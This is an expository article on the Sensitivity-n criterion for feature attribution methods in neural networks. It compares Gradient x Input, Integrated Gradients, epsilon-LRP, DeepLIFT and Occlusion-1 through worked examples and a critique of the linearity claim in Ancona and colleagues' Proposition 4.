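# Sensitivity-n: testing whether feature attributions add up to the effect of removing features

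## Attribution, removal and baseline

Sensitivity-n is a criterion for judging feature attributions, which are numbers that express how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. A method satisfies it for a given n if the attributions of every set of n features add up to the change in output when those features are removed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues introduced the criterion in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which also compares five attribution methods. Both the attributions and the removal depend on conventions that a newcomer would not know.

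A neural network takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_N) and returns one score for each of C possible answers, S₁(x) to S_C(x). For a classifier of handwritten digits, the input might be the 784 brightness values of a 28 × 28 image, and the output ten scores, one per digit. An explanation concerns one of these scores, the target output S_c(x), which is usually the score of the correct class. A feature is one entry of the input or a group of entries. Ancona and colleagues add up the three colour channels of each pixel in colour images, and the components of each word's vector in text.

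An attribution is a signed number R_i for feature i, positive if the feature raised the target output and negative if the feature lowered it. It applies to only one input and one output, so the same pixel position can score high in one photograph and low in another.

### Why removal means substitution

Removing a feature and computing the output again would show what the feature contributes, but a trained network cannot run with an input missing. Its first layer multiplies every input by a fixed weight and sums the results, so each position has to hold some number, and no number represents a missing feature. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) catalogued 26 explanation methods that rely on removal, and they state the difficulty formally. The trained model is a function of the complete feature vector. Removal requires a second function, constructed from the first,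 that takes the vector and a chosen subset of features and whose value stays the same however the features outside the subset vary.

There are many ways to remove features. One can train a separate model for every subset of features, but N features have 2^N subsets, and the predictions then come from models other than the one under study. One can average the output over values that the missing features might have taken, which requires a distribution to sample from and many runs of the network. One can also blur part of an image, though Covert and colleagues argue that this does not fully remove the features, because the blurred image still depends on the original pixels.

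Removing a feature takes the least computation when we overwrite it with a fixed value and run the network as usual. That value is the feature's baseline, and the vector of these values, x̄, is the baseline input. For a set T of features, the removal effect d(T) is S_c(x) minus the output with every feature in T at its baseline. Ancona and colleagues use zero as the baseline throughout.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that attribution needs a baseline because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. They recommend an input that scores near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image. One argument for zero is mathematical. If a network has no additive constants (biases) and its nonlinear functions all pass through the origin, an all-zero input produces an all-zero output. Ancona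 and colleagues report that the output is often close to zero even with biases, but they still call the choice of zero arbitrary. Whatever the baseline value, a removed pixel is indistinguishable from one that had that value already. With a black baseline, for example, the network receives the same input whether a pixel is black because the scene is dark or because somebody blacked it out. This ambiguity is part of why researchers still argue about baselines.

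### The five methods

Gradient × Input multiplies each feature by the slope of the output with respect to it:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes as x_i moves a little. Multiplying it by x_i estimates the effect of setting x_i to zero, assuming that rate stays constant all the way to zero. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this estimate as a first-order Taylor approximation.

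Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces the slope at one point by its average along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. The attributions add up to S_c(x) − S_c(x̄), a property called completeness.

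The third method, ε-LRP, comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts from the score of the target output and hands it back through the network layer by layer, each unit dividing what it has received among its inputs in proportion to what they fed into it. Write x_i for the activation of unit i in one layer, w_ji for its weight into unit j of the next, b_j for that unit's bias, and z_j = Σ_i w_ji x_i + b_j for the total that unit j receives. The relevance r_i of unit i is

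$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji} x_i}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, r_j$$

and the relevances at the input layer are the attributions. The small constant ε stops the fraction from exploding when z_j is close to zero. Some of the score never reaches the input, since the biases take a share and ε absorbs a little more.

DeepLIFT, in the version with the so-called Rescale rule, hands back a difference where ε-LRP hands back a score. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on both the input and the baseline, and divide the gap between the two outputs among the units according to how far each has moved from its baseline activation:

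$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji} (x_i - \bar{x}_i)}{z_j - \bar{z}_j}\, r_j$$

DeepLIFT starts from the value S_c(x) − S_c(x̄), and the biases cancel out of the denominator. Like Integrated Gradients, it satisfies completeness, at least in networks that do not multiply activations together.

Occlusion-1 needs no derivatives. It removes one feature, runs the network again and records the fall in output:

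$$R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i = 0]})$$

This is the removal effect of a set with one member. The idea comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013). In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, they slid a grey square across photographs to check whether a classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and with the dog's ball still in view, the top label became "tennis ball". Ancona and colleagues shrink the square to a single feature. This requires one run of the network per feature, whereas the number of runs for the other four methods does not grow with the number of features.

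### Gradients with a changed slope

ε-LRP and DeepLIFT look like accounting schemes and not much like calculus. Ancona and colleagues proved that both are gradients in which a different number stands in for the slope of each nonlinearity.

In an ordinary network layer, unit j computes z_j and then applies a nonlinear function f, so that its activation is f(z_j). To get the derivative of the target output with respect to x_i, one follows every path from input i to the output, multiplies together all the weights and all the slopes f′(z) along the path, and sums over paths. Now replace f′(z) by some other quantity g and call the result ∂^g S_c/∂x_i. Then

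$$\epsilon\text{-LRP:}\quad R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial^{g} S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad g = \frac{f(z)}{z}$$

$$\text{DeepLIFT:}\quad R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \cdot \frac{\partial^{g} S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad g = \frac{f(z) - f(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}}$$

The proof for ε-LRP is short if ε is small enough to ignore. Suppose the relevance of unit j equals its activation times some factor, f(z_j)·m_j. This holds at the output, where relevance equals activation and the factor is 1. Unit i receives the fraction w_ji x_i / z_j of that relevance, or x_i · w_ji · (f(z_j)/z_j) · m_j. Summed over j, the relevance of unit i is therefore also its activation times a factor. This step multiplies m_j by a weight and the ratio f(z_j)/z_j, where the chain rule would use a weight and a slope. Repeating the step down to the input gives the formula.

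For the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), the ratio f(z)/z and the slope are both 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP is therefore equivalent to Gradient × Input, as Shrikumar and colleagues had already shown in 2016 by cancelling the activations of successive layers against each other. With other nonlinearities, the two methods differ, sometimes greatly. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is about one half at z = 0.01, so the ratio there is about 50, while the slope never exceeds one quarter.

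DeepLIFT uses the slope of the line between two points on the curve of f, one from the baseline and one from the input. This slope matches the ε-LRP ratio when the baseline is zero, the network has no biases and f(0) = 0, because every unit is then zero on the baseline input. DeepLIFT (Rescale) is not equivalent to Gradient × Input in general, although *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, says it is. A network with two inputs is enough to provide a counterexample.

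Shrikumar and colleagues use such a network to illustrate saturation. Its output is S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. The output is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), and either feature alone would be enough to produce an output of 1. The hidden unit receives z = −1 at the input and z̄ = 1 at the baseline.

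| Method | Slope at the hidden unit | Attribution to each feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0, the slope at z = −1 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-LRP | 0/(−1) = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 for half the path, then 0: average 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Occlusion-1 | 0 all the way while one feature moves | 0 | 0 |

The last row uses another result from Ancona and colleagues, who also showed that Occlusion-1, like Integrated Gradients, equals the input times an average slope. The two methods average over different paths. Occlusion-1 moves one feature between zero and its actual value and keeps the others fixed, while Integrated Gradients moves all the features together. In this example, the function is flat along the whole Occlusion-1 path but sloped along half of the Integrated Gradients path.

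Sundararajan and colleagues criticize DeepLIFT and LRP because their substitute slopes can give different attributions for the same input to two networks that compute the same function through different internal arrangements. This can happen because the chain rule holds for derivatives but not, in general, for ratios of finite differences. Integrated Gradients depends only on the function's derivatives and Occlusion-1 only on its outputs, so neither has this problem.

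### Local and global attribution

All five formulas multiply something like a slope by the input, or by its distance from the baseline. Earlier work often defended this multiplication because it makes heatmaps sharper. Ancona and colleagues offer a better reason, that the slope alone and the product measure different things.

The paper's example is a model of the capital that two investments will have produced after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, are local attributions, which describe how the output responds to a tiny change around the current input. An additional dollar returns nearly ten times as much in the second investment as in the first. If the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the final capital is $115,000, of which the first contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000. (The paper mistakenly prints the second contribution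 as $1,000, but its own total requires $10,000.) These contributions are global attributions, measured relative to a baseline of having invested nothing, and they rank the first investment above the second.

Both rankings are valid. Local attributions are useful for changing the output, for example by constructing an adversarial input, such as an image altered slightly to make a classifier fail. To learn how the features present in the input contributed to the output, one needs global attributions, and these are what removal tests check. Saliency maps, which show the gradient's absolute value, are local. Ancona and colleagues class all five methods above as global.

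Gradient × Input is intended as a global method, but it doesn't always give a feature's actual contribution. In the investment model, the slope is the same everywhere, so multiplying it by the amount invested gives the exact contribution, and the other four methods give the same answer. In the saturating network, the slope at the input doesn't show how far the output has moved from its baseline value, so multiplying it by the input gives the wrong contribution. The global methods disagree with one another when the model is nonlinear.

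### A disagreement over a handwritten zero

Ancona and colleagues found such a disagreement on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a convolutional network (one that passes small filters over the image) with sigmoid nonlinearities and compared two attribution maps for a picture of a zero. Integrated Gradients gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle of the digit, while Occlusion-1 did not and produced a more scattered map.

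The Integrated Gradients map looks more convincing than the Occlusion-1 map because it is tidier and highlights the empty centre, which is a sensible reason for reading the shape as a zero. Ancona and colleagues distrust such visual judgements because people favour explanations that match their expectations, whether or not the network works that way. So they ranked the pixels by each method's attributions, set them to zero one at a time from the highest down, and tracked the target output. The output fell faster at first under the Occlusion-1 ranking, but after about 20 removals the Integrated Gradients ranking produced the larger drop.

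In their interpretation, Occlusion-1 better describes each pixel in isolation, while Integrated Gradients better captures the combined effect of many pixels. A single pixel in the empty centre may matter little while its neighbours stay empty, but deleting many of these pixels lowers the score. The two-input network behaves the same way. Occlusion-1 assigns no importance to either feature, although together they account for the entire output.

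Pixel values ranged from −1 for background to 1 for the pen stroke, so zero was mid-grey, and "removing" an empty pixel by setting it to zero painted it halfway towards ink. This is also why Integrated Gradients could assign attribution to the empty centre. If the baseline had been the background value, the factor x_i − x̄_i would have been zero for every empty pixel, and so would the attribution.

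Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to such experiments because an image with altered pixels may resemble nothing in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. They therefore abandoned empirical evaluation and argued from axioms. Their objection applies here, since MNIST contains no zeros with grey specks in the hole. But it does less to explain why the two curves cross, because the pixels are altered in the same way for both rankings.

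The more immediate limits are that the experiment used one image, one network and only the order of the pixels. An attribution method could rank every pixel correctly and still assign numbers far too large or too small to account for the drop. Ancona and colleagues proposed Sensitivity-n to test their reading systematically. It compares the numbers themselves and can be repeated for sets of one pixel, twenty or several hundred.

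## The Sensitivity-n property

With |T| for the number of features in a set T, an attribution method satisfies Sensitivity-n if

$$\sum_{i \in T} R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_T = 0]}) = d(T) \qquad \text{for every } T \text{ with } |T| = n$$

where the input on the right has every feature in T at zero, the baseline that Ancona and colleagues use. In words: choose any n features and add up their attributions, and the total is exactly what the output loses when all n go at once.

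The equation must hold for every set of the chosen size. For pairs of pixels, that includes two neighbours on a pen stroke and two background pixels in opposite corners. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) presents this as an advantage over removal tests that consider only the most or least important features. The condition also fixes the scale of the attributions, since doubling them all doubles only the left side of each equation.

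The equations test different things depending on n. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the attributions must capture the importance of individual features when the sets are small, and the combined importance of many features when the sets are large.

The baseline matters too, because it determines d(T). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, compare two baselines for the model x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. Removing either feature or both lowers the output from 1 to 0, so these attributions satisfy Sensitivity-2 but fail Sensitivity-1. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature is already at its baseline value, so Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1), which satisfies both Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2.

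### A model with four features

A slightly larger model is enough to show how the property behaves at different sizes:

$$S = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3x_4$$

The input is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the baseline is zero for every feature. The output is 6 at the input and 0 at the baseline. There are 15 non-empty sets of features to remove:

| n | Removal effect d(T) of each set |
|---|---|
| 1 | {1}: 1, {2}: 2, {3}: 3, {4}: 3 |
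| 2 | {1,2}: 3, {1,3}: 4, {1,4}: 4, {2,3}: 5, {2,4}: 5, {3,4}: 3 |
| 3 | {1,2,3}: 6, {1,2,4}: 6, {1,3,4}: 4, {2,3,4}: 5 |
| 4 | {1,2,3,4}: 6 |

Features 1 and 2 each contribute a fixed amount, whatever else is present. Features 3 and 4 interact, so the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is present. Setting either to zero makes their product zero, and removing the other afterwards has no further effect, so d({3,4}) is 3, not 6.

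### One equation for each set

For a given input, the removal effects are known numbers that anyone can compute by running the model. The unknowns are the N attributions. Sensitivity-n is therefore a system of linear equations with one equation for each set of n features, which makes

$$\binom{N}{n} = \frac{N!}{n!\,(N-n)!}$$

equations in N unknowns. Whether a solution exists, and whether there is more than one, depends on n.

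For **n = 1**, each equation has one unknown, R_i = d({i}). This is the definition of Occlusion-1, so any method that satisfies Sensitivity-1 must produce the same attributions as Occlusion-1, which are (1, 2, 3, 3) in the example.

When **n = N**, only one set contains all the features, so the only equation is completeness. (Completeness is also called summation-to-delta in work on DeepLIFT, and efficiency in cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint payoff among players.) In the example, the four attributions must add up to 6. Integrated Gradients gives (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5). The slope with respect to x₃ is 3x₄, which rises from 0 to 3 along the path and so averages 1.5, and the same holds for x₄. But (6, 0, 0, 0) and (100, −94, 0, 0) also satisfy the equation.

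Because of this freedom, even sensible methods can give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two complete methods on min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first feature, because that feature is the smaller one all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches features from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over all orders, gives each feature 1/2. They concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, show the same freedom for functions of two features. Completeness fixes the sum of the two attributions, so they map the difference, and the maps vary visibly between complete methods.

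**n = N − 1.** Every set leaves out exactly one feature, so there are N equations again. Write K for the sum of all the attributions. The set without feature j gives K − R_j = d(all but j). Adding these equations over all j gives (N − 1)K on the left, and therefore

$$K = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_j d(\text{all but } j), \qquad R_j = K - d(\text{all but } j)$$

This is again the only solution. In the example, the four removal effects are 5, 4, 6 and 6. They add up to 21, so K = 7 and the attributions are (2, 3, 1, 1).

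These numbers nearly reverse the Occlusion-1 ranking. Features 3 and 4 had the highest attributions at n = 1 and now have the lowest. Occlusion-1 measures how much the output drops when one feature is removed from the full input. Removing N − 1 features leaves a single feature on an otherwise blank input, so the solution for n = N − 1 ranks features by the effect each has on its own, which is zero for features 3 and 4.

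The solution also handles interactions oddly. Each feature receives its solo effect, here 1, 2, 0 and 0, plus an equal share of what the solo effects do not explain. That remainder is 6 − 3 = 3. Each equation covers only N − 1 features, whose shares must add up to the whole remainder, so each share is 3/3 = 1. The four shares then total 4 instead of 3, and the attributions add up to 7 instead of 6.

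Even features that do nothing receive the equal share. If we add a fifth input that does not appear in the formula for S, the solution for n = 4 becomes (1.75, 2.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), and the irrelevant input scores as high as the two that form the product. This violates the axiom Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b), which requires a feature to receive zero if the function does not depend on it. Satisfying Sensitivity-n at a single size is therefore weak evidence that an attribution is sensible.

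For n from 2 to N − 2, there are more equations than unknowns. Four features form six pairs. An image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels has only 784 attributions to choose, but its pixels form 306,936 pairs, and for sets of 392 pixels the number of equations exceeds 10²³⁴.

Having more equations than unknowns does not by itself rule out a solution, since some equations might repeat what others already imply. To see what the model would have to satisfy, take two features i and k, and a set U of n − 1 companions that contains neither. Subtract the equation for U with k from the equation for U with i. The companions' attributions cancel, which leaves

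$$R_i - R_k = d(U \cup \{i\}) - d(U \cup \{k\})$$

The left side does not depend on U, so the right side must be the same for every choice of companions. At n = 1 there are no companions, and at n = N − 1 the companions are all the remaining features, so in both cases there is only one choice and the differences cannot conflict. For pairs drawn from 784 pixels, any given i and k have 782 possible companions, and all 782 differences must agree. If the differences agree for every i and k, the system has exactly one solution.

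The four-feature model fails this test at n = 2. With feature 2 as the companion, R₁ − R₃ must be d({1,2}) − d({2,3}) = 3 − 5 = −2. With feature 4 as the companion, it must be d({1,4}) − d({3,4}) = 4 − 3 = 1. Because these values differ, no attribution method can satisfy Sensitivity-2 here. According to Ancona and colleagues, the difficulty is that one number per feature does not provide enough degrees of freedom to capture nonlinear interactions.

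For highly symmetric nonlinear models, attributions can satisfy Sensitivity-n at any chosen n, but they may have to change with n. For S = x₁x₂x₃x₄ at (1, 1, 1, 1), removing any non-empty set of features lowers the output by exactly 1, so giving every feature an attribution of 1/n satisfies Sensitivity-n. Each feature gets 1 when n = 1, 1/2 when n = 2, and 1/4 when n = 4. For the methods that Ancona and colleagues study, a single set of attributions works at every n only if the model behaves linearly, a theorem that the next section discusses.

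Back in the first model, the three sets of attributions found so far satisfy the following numbers of equations:

| Attributions | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1: (1, 2, 3, 3) | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Integrated Gradients: (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5) | 2 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Solution for n = 3: (2, 3, 1, 1) | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 1 |

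Whether Occlusion-1 and Integrated Gradients give the correct sum depends on how many of features 3 and 4 are in T. Occlusion-1 assigns the full 3 to each feature, so its sum is correct when T contains at most one of them and too high by 3 when T contains both. Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 to each, so its sum is correct when T contains both or neither and too low by 1.5 when T contains just one. The attributions (2, 3, 1, 1) satisfy only the equations used to derive them.

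### What each method guarantees

Occlusion-1 satisfies Sensitivity-1 for any model, provided that the test replaces features with the same values as the method did. Integrated Gradients satisfies Sensitivity-N if the test uses the method's baseline and the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. This covers networks of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling units. Implementations approximate the integral in a finite number of steps, so Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the attributions add up to the change in output, and to take more steps if they don't. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model because it was so nonlinear.

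DeepLIFT satisfies Sensitivity-N as long as the network does not multiply activations together. Its Rescale rule, from Shrikumar and colleagues, applies to nonlinear functions with one input, such as a ReLU, but a product has two. Ancona and colleagues keep the ordinary derivative for nonlinear operations with several inputs, and they give ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) as an example where DeepLIFT then fails Sensitivity-N.

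At the input (2, 1), both factors equal 1, so the output is 1 and its derivative with respect to each factor is also 1. At the zero baseline, the output is 0. From the baseline to the input, the first ReLU's output rises from 0 to 1 while its input rises from −1 to 1, so its substitute slope is 1/2. The second ReLU's substitute slope is 1. The attributions are 2 · 1/2 = 1 and 1 · 1 = 1, which add up to 2, twice the change in output. Integrated Gradients gives 3/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1. Products like this are common in recurrent networks such as LSTMs, where units called gates multiply other activations to control how much passes through.

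ε-LRP needs more conditions. If the network has no biases, every nonlinearity satisfies f(0) = 0 and ε is negligible, the method coincides with DeepLIFT at a zero baseline and inherits its guarantee. Dropping either of the first two conditions can break completeness in a network with a single unit:

- With a bias: Shrikumar and colleagues consider the unit ReLU(x − 10). At x = 11 its output is 1, and at the baseline it is 0. ε-LRP attributes 11 to x and leaves −10 with the bias, which is not a feature. DeepLIFT attributes 1 to x.
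- With f(0) ≠ 0: a sigmoid unit without a bias outputs about 0.73 at x = 1 and 0.5 at x = 0. ε-LRP attributes all 0.73 to x, although setting x to zero lowers the output by only 0.23.

Bach and colleagues define layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) by a conservation constraint, under which the relevances in each layer add up to the output f(x). Completeness instead requires the attributions to add up to f(x) minus the output at the baseline. The sigmoid unit conserves relevance but violates completeness, because its output at the baseline isn't zero. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless infer completeness from the conservation constraint, and Yeh and colleagues list LRP among the complete methods.

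Gradient × Input is not guaranteed to satisfy Sensitivity-n for any n in general. In a ReLU network without biases, it equals ε-LRP and so satisfies Sensitivity-N. In the four-feature model, it gives (1, 2, 3, 3), the same as Occlusion-1, because the output is linear in each feature when the others are fixed. The two methods give different attributions if the output flattens out between a feature's baseline and its input value.

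### Other properties with similar names

The Sensitivity(a) axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues requires a feature to have a non-zero attribution if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the output differs as well. Any non-zero value satisfies the axiom, even one with the wrong sign. The gradient violates the axiom on a one-input version of the saturating network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), because it is zero at x = 2 although the output there differs from its baseline value by 1.

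Sensitivity-n requires much more. When only feature i differs from its baseline, removing a set of features has an effect only if the set contains i. For any n below N, the equations then force R_i to equal the whole change in output and every other attribution to be zero, so Sensitivity(a) follows. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that completeness also implies Sensitivity(a). This holds for Integrated Gradients, which gives zero to any feature at its baseline value, but not in general. A method that always assigned the whole change to the first feature, even when a different feature had changed, would be complete but would violate the axiom.

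Conversely, Occlusion-1 satisfies Sensitivity(a) without being complete. Raw saliency is not such a method, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as one. Saliency is the gradient's absolute value, and the function above is a counterexample.

Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, measures how unstable an explanation is. Write Φ(x) for the vector of attributions at input x. The measure is the largest change in this vector over all inputs y within a small distance r:

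$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|$$

Low max-sensitivity is better, because an explanation that changes a lot after a tiny change to the input is hard to trust. The formula does not compare the attributions with the model's output, so a method that returned the same attributions for every input would have a perfect score of zero, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge. That method would fail Sensitivity-n on almost any model.

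Murphy and Shrestha use both measures in one paper, Sensitivity-n for image classifiers and max-sensitivity for models of tabular data. To measure max-sensitivity, they moved each input a distance of 0.1 in 50 random directions and recorded the largest normalized change in the attributions. On a model of Californian house prices, this largest change averaged 80.6 for the plain gradient and 6.8 for their own method.

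Terminology differs across papers. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) uses "sensitivity" for the stability of attributions and "fidelity" for the correlation between summed attributions and removal effects, which is the usual measure of Sensitivity-n in practice. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses "sensitivity" for how removing the k highest-ranked features affects the prediction, a measure also known as comprehensiveness. This measure uses the attributions only to choose which features to remove and doesn't add them up.

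## Linear and additive models: when the property holds for every subset size

None of the five methods guarantees Sensitivity-n at more than one subset size for an arbitrary model. Ancona and colleagues state in Proposition 4 that all five satisfy it at every size if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task at hand. In that case, the methods also give identical attributions.

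The "if" half is nearly right, but the "only if" half is false as stated. The property depends on whether removal effects add up, which they also do in many nonlinear models. The counterexamples and the repaired proof below do not come from published sources, except where the text credits a named work, but readers can check each of them by hand.

### What the proof assumes about a linear model

The proof defines a linear model as one whose target output has the form

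$$S_c(x) = \sum_i (a_i x_i + b_i)$$

This model is, strictly speaking, affine because of the constants b_i, but they cancel out of every removal effect. Setting x_i to zero lowers the output by a_i x_i whatever values the other features have, so d(T) is the sum of a_i x_i over the features in T. We still need to show that every method gives feature i the attribution a_i x_i.

For three of the methods, this follows from the function alone. The slope with respect to x_i is a_i everywhere, so Gradient × Input gives a_i x_i, Integrated Gradients averages a constant, and Occlusion-1 measures a drop of a_i x_i. ε-LRP and DeepLIFT also depend on the units inside the network, so for them the proof needs another premise, that every nonlinearity f in a linear model must be the identity function, f(z) = z. The substitute slopes in both methods then equal 1, and both reduce to Gradient × Input.

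But a network can compute a linear function with nonlinear units. For example, a network with one input x and two sigmoid units can compute S = σ(x) + σ(−x), where σ is the sigmoid function. The sum is 1 for every x, so removing x has no effect and its attribution should be 0. However, ε-LRP passes each unit's whole activation back to x, giving it an attribution of σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1.

DeepLIFT gets this network right, since it satisfies completeness and there is only one feature to receive the credit. With two features it can fail. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two networks:

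$$F = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)), \qquad G = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$$

F and G are equal for all inputs, but at (3, 1) DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for F and (2, −1) for G. A larger network that outputs x₁ + x₂ + F − G therefore computes x₁ + x₂, so its attributions at this input should be (3, 1). DeepLIFT gives (2.5, 1.5), which satisfies completeness but fails Sensitivity-1.

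The "if" half therefore holds for all five methods when the units are linear, and for Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion-1 whenever the function itself is linear. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) extends the equivalence to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. A linear function has a constant gradient, so averaging leaves it unchanged, and multiplying it by the input again gives a_i x_i.

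The argument also requires that removing a feature means replacing it with a fixed value. Some methods instead average the output over the likely values of the missing features, given the features that remain. Sarpong and Commey note that this matches averaging without conditioning on the remaining features only if the features are independent. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, discuss the linear model x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (1, 1), for features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation α. The removal effects under conditional averaging can be derived from their set-up. Removing the first feature lowers the output by 1 − α rather than 1, because the second still carries information about it. Removing the second lowers the output by 3 − 3α, and removing both lowers it by 4. The single effects add up to 4 − 4α, so no attribution can satisfy both Sensitivity-1 and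 Sensitivity-2 unless the correlation is zero, even though the model is linear.

### Additivity instead of linearity

Fix one input and a baseline, and ask whether any attributions could satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n. The equations for n = 1 leave no choice, since they require R_i = d({i}). Substituting these values into the equations for larger sets gives

$$d(T) = \sum_{i \in T} d(\{i\}) \qquad \text{for every set } T$$

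When this condition holds, the model is additive at the input, and Occlusion-1 satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n. When it doesn't hold, nothing can.

Cooperative game theorists call a game inessential if it meets this condition, meaning that each coalition obtains the same value together as its members would obtain separately (Stern and Tettenhorst, 2017, *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game*). A player then adds the same amount to any coalition, so the Shapley value, which averages these amounts over all orders of joining, is what the player would obtain alone. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives the example of a company with independent divisions, whose profit is the sum of the divisions' profits plus a baseline. Each division's profit can be any function of its own budget, even a very nonlinear one, and the attribution stays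 just as simple.

The model x₁² + x₂ is additive. At the input (2, 3), removing the first feature lowers the output by 4, from 7 to 3. Removing the second lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 7, the sum of the separate effects. Occlusion-1 gives (4, 3) and satisfies every equation. Integrated Gradients gives the same result, because the slope with respect to x₁ rises from 0 to 4 along the path and averages 2. If the network computes the square with a unit f(z) = z², DeepLIFT and ε-LRP both use the substitute slope 4/2 = 2 and also give (4, 3). Gradient × Input uses the slope at the input, which is 4, so it gives (8, 3) and fails at both subset sizes.

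*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) helps explain this split by showing that many attribution methods amount to fitting a linear function to the model, each in a different neighbourhood of the input. Integrated Gradients fits the slopes along the whole line from the baseline to the input, while Gradient × Input fits them only near the input. On a curve such as x₁², the slope changes along the line, and only its average over the whole line gives the total rise.

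The model x₁² + x₂ is a counterexample to Proposition 4 if the proposition concerns each method separately, because four of the five methods satisfy the property for every subset size even though the model is not linear. If the proposition concerns all five methods jointly, the model is not a counterexample, because Gradient × Input does not satisfy the property for every size.

The model ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) isn't linear, but all five methods satisfy Sensitivity-n on it for both subset sizes at every input. It equals 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (−1, 0), and a linear function with those values would equal 1/2 at (0, 0), where this one is 0. The methods still satisfy Sensitivity-n because each ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, so moving a feature from its value to the zero baseline never crosses the kink. Each method therefore gives feature i exactly ReLU(x_i).

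Whether the model nevertheless "behaves linearly" depends on its inputs. The proof's conclusions also hold if the model is linear on the restricted domain of the task's inputs. This condition is met for features that are never negative, such as brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, because the model is then x₁ + x₂. It would not be met for the handwritten digits that Ancona and colleagues scaled to run from −1 to 1, because no single coefficient a_i fits both positive and negative values. The condition could be loosened to allow different coefficients for different inputs, but it would then no longer describe a linear model on any fixed domain. Ancona and colleagues call a shallow classifier of film reviews nearly linear and explain that each word contributes independently of its context, which is a description of additivity.

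For methods that depend only on the function, one can say exactly which models pass at every input. Suppose a model is additive at every input, always with the zero baseline. Switching on one feature at a time from the blank input then shows that

$$S_c(x) = S_c(0) + \sum_i h_i(x_i), \qquad h_i(0) = 0$$

where h_i can be any function of one feature. The converse also holds, and Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version for groups of features. Occlusion-1 satisfies every size on exactly these models, and so does Integrated Gradients if the functions h_i are smooth enough to integrate their slopes.

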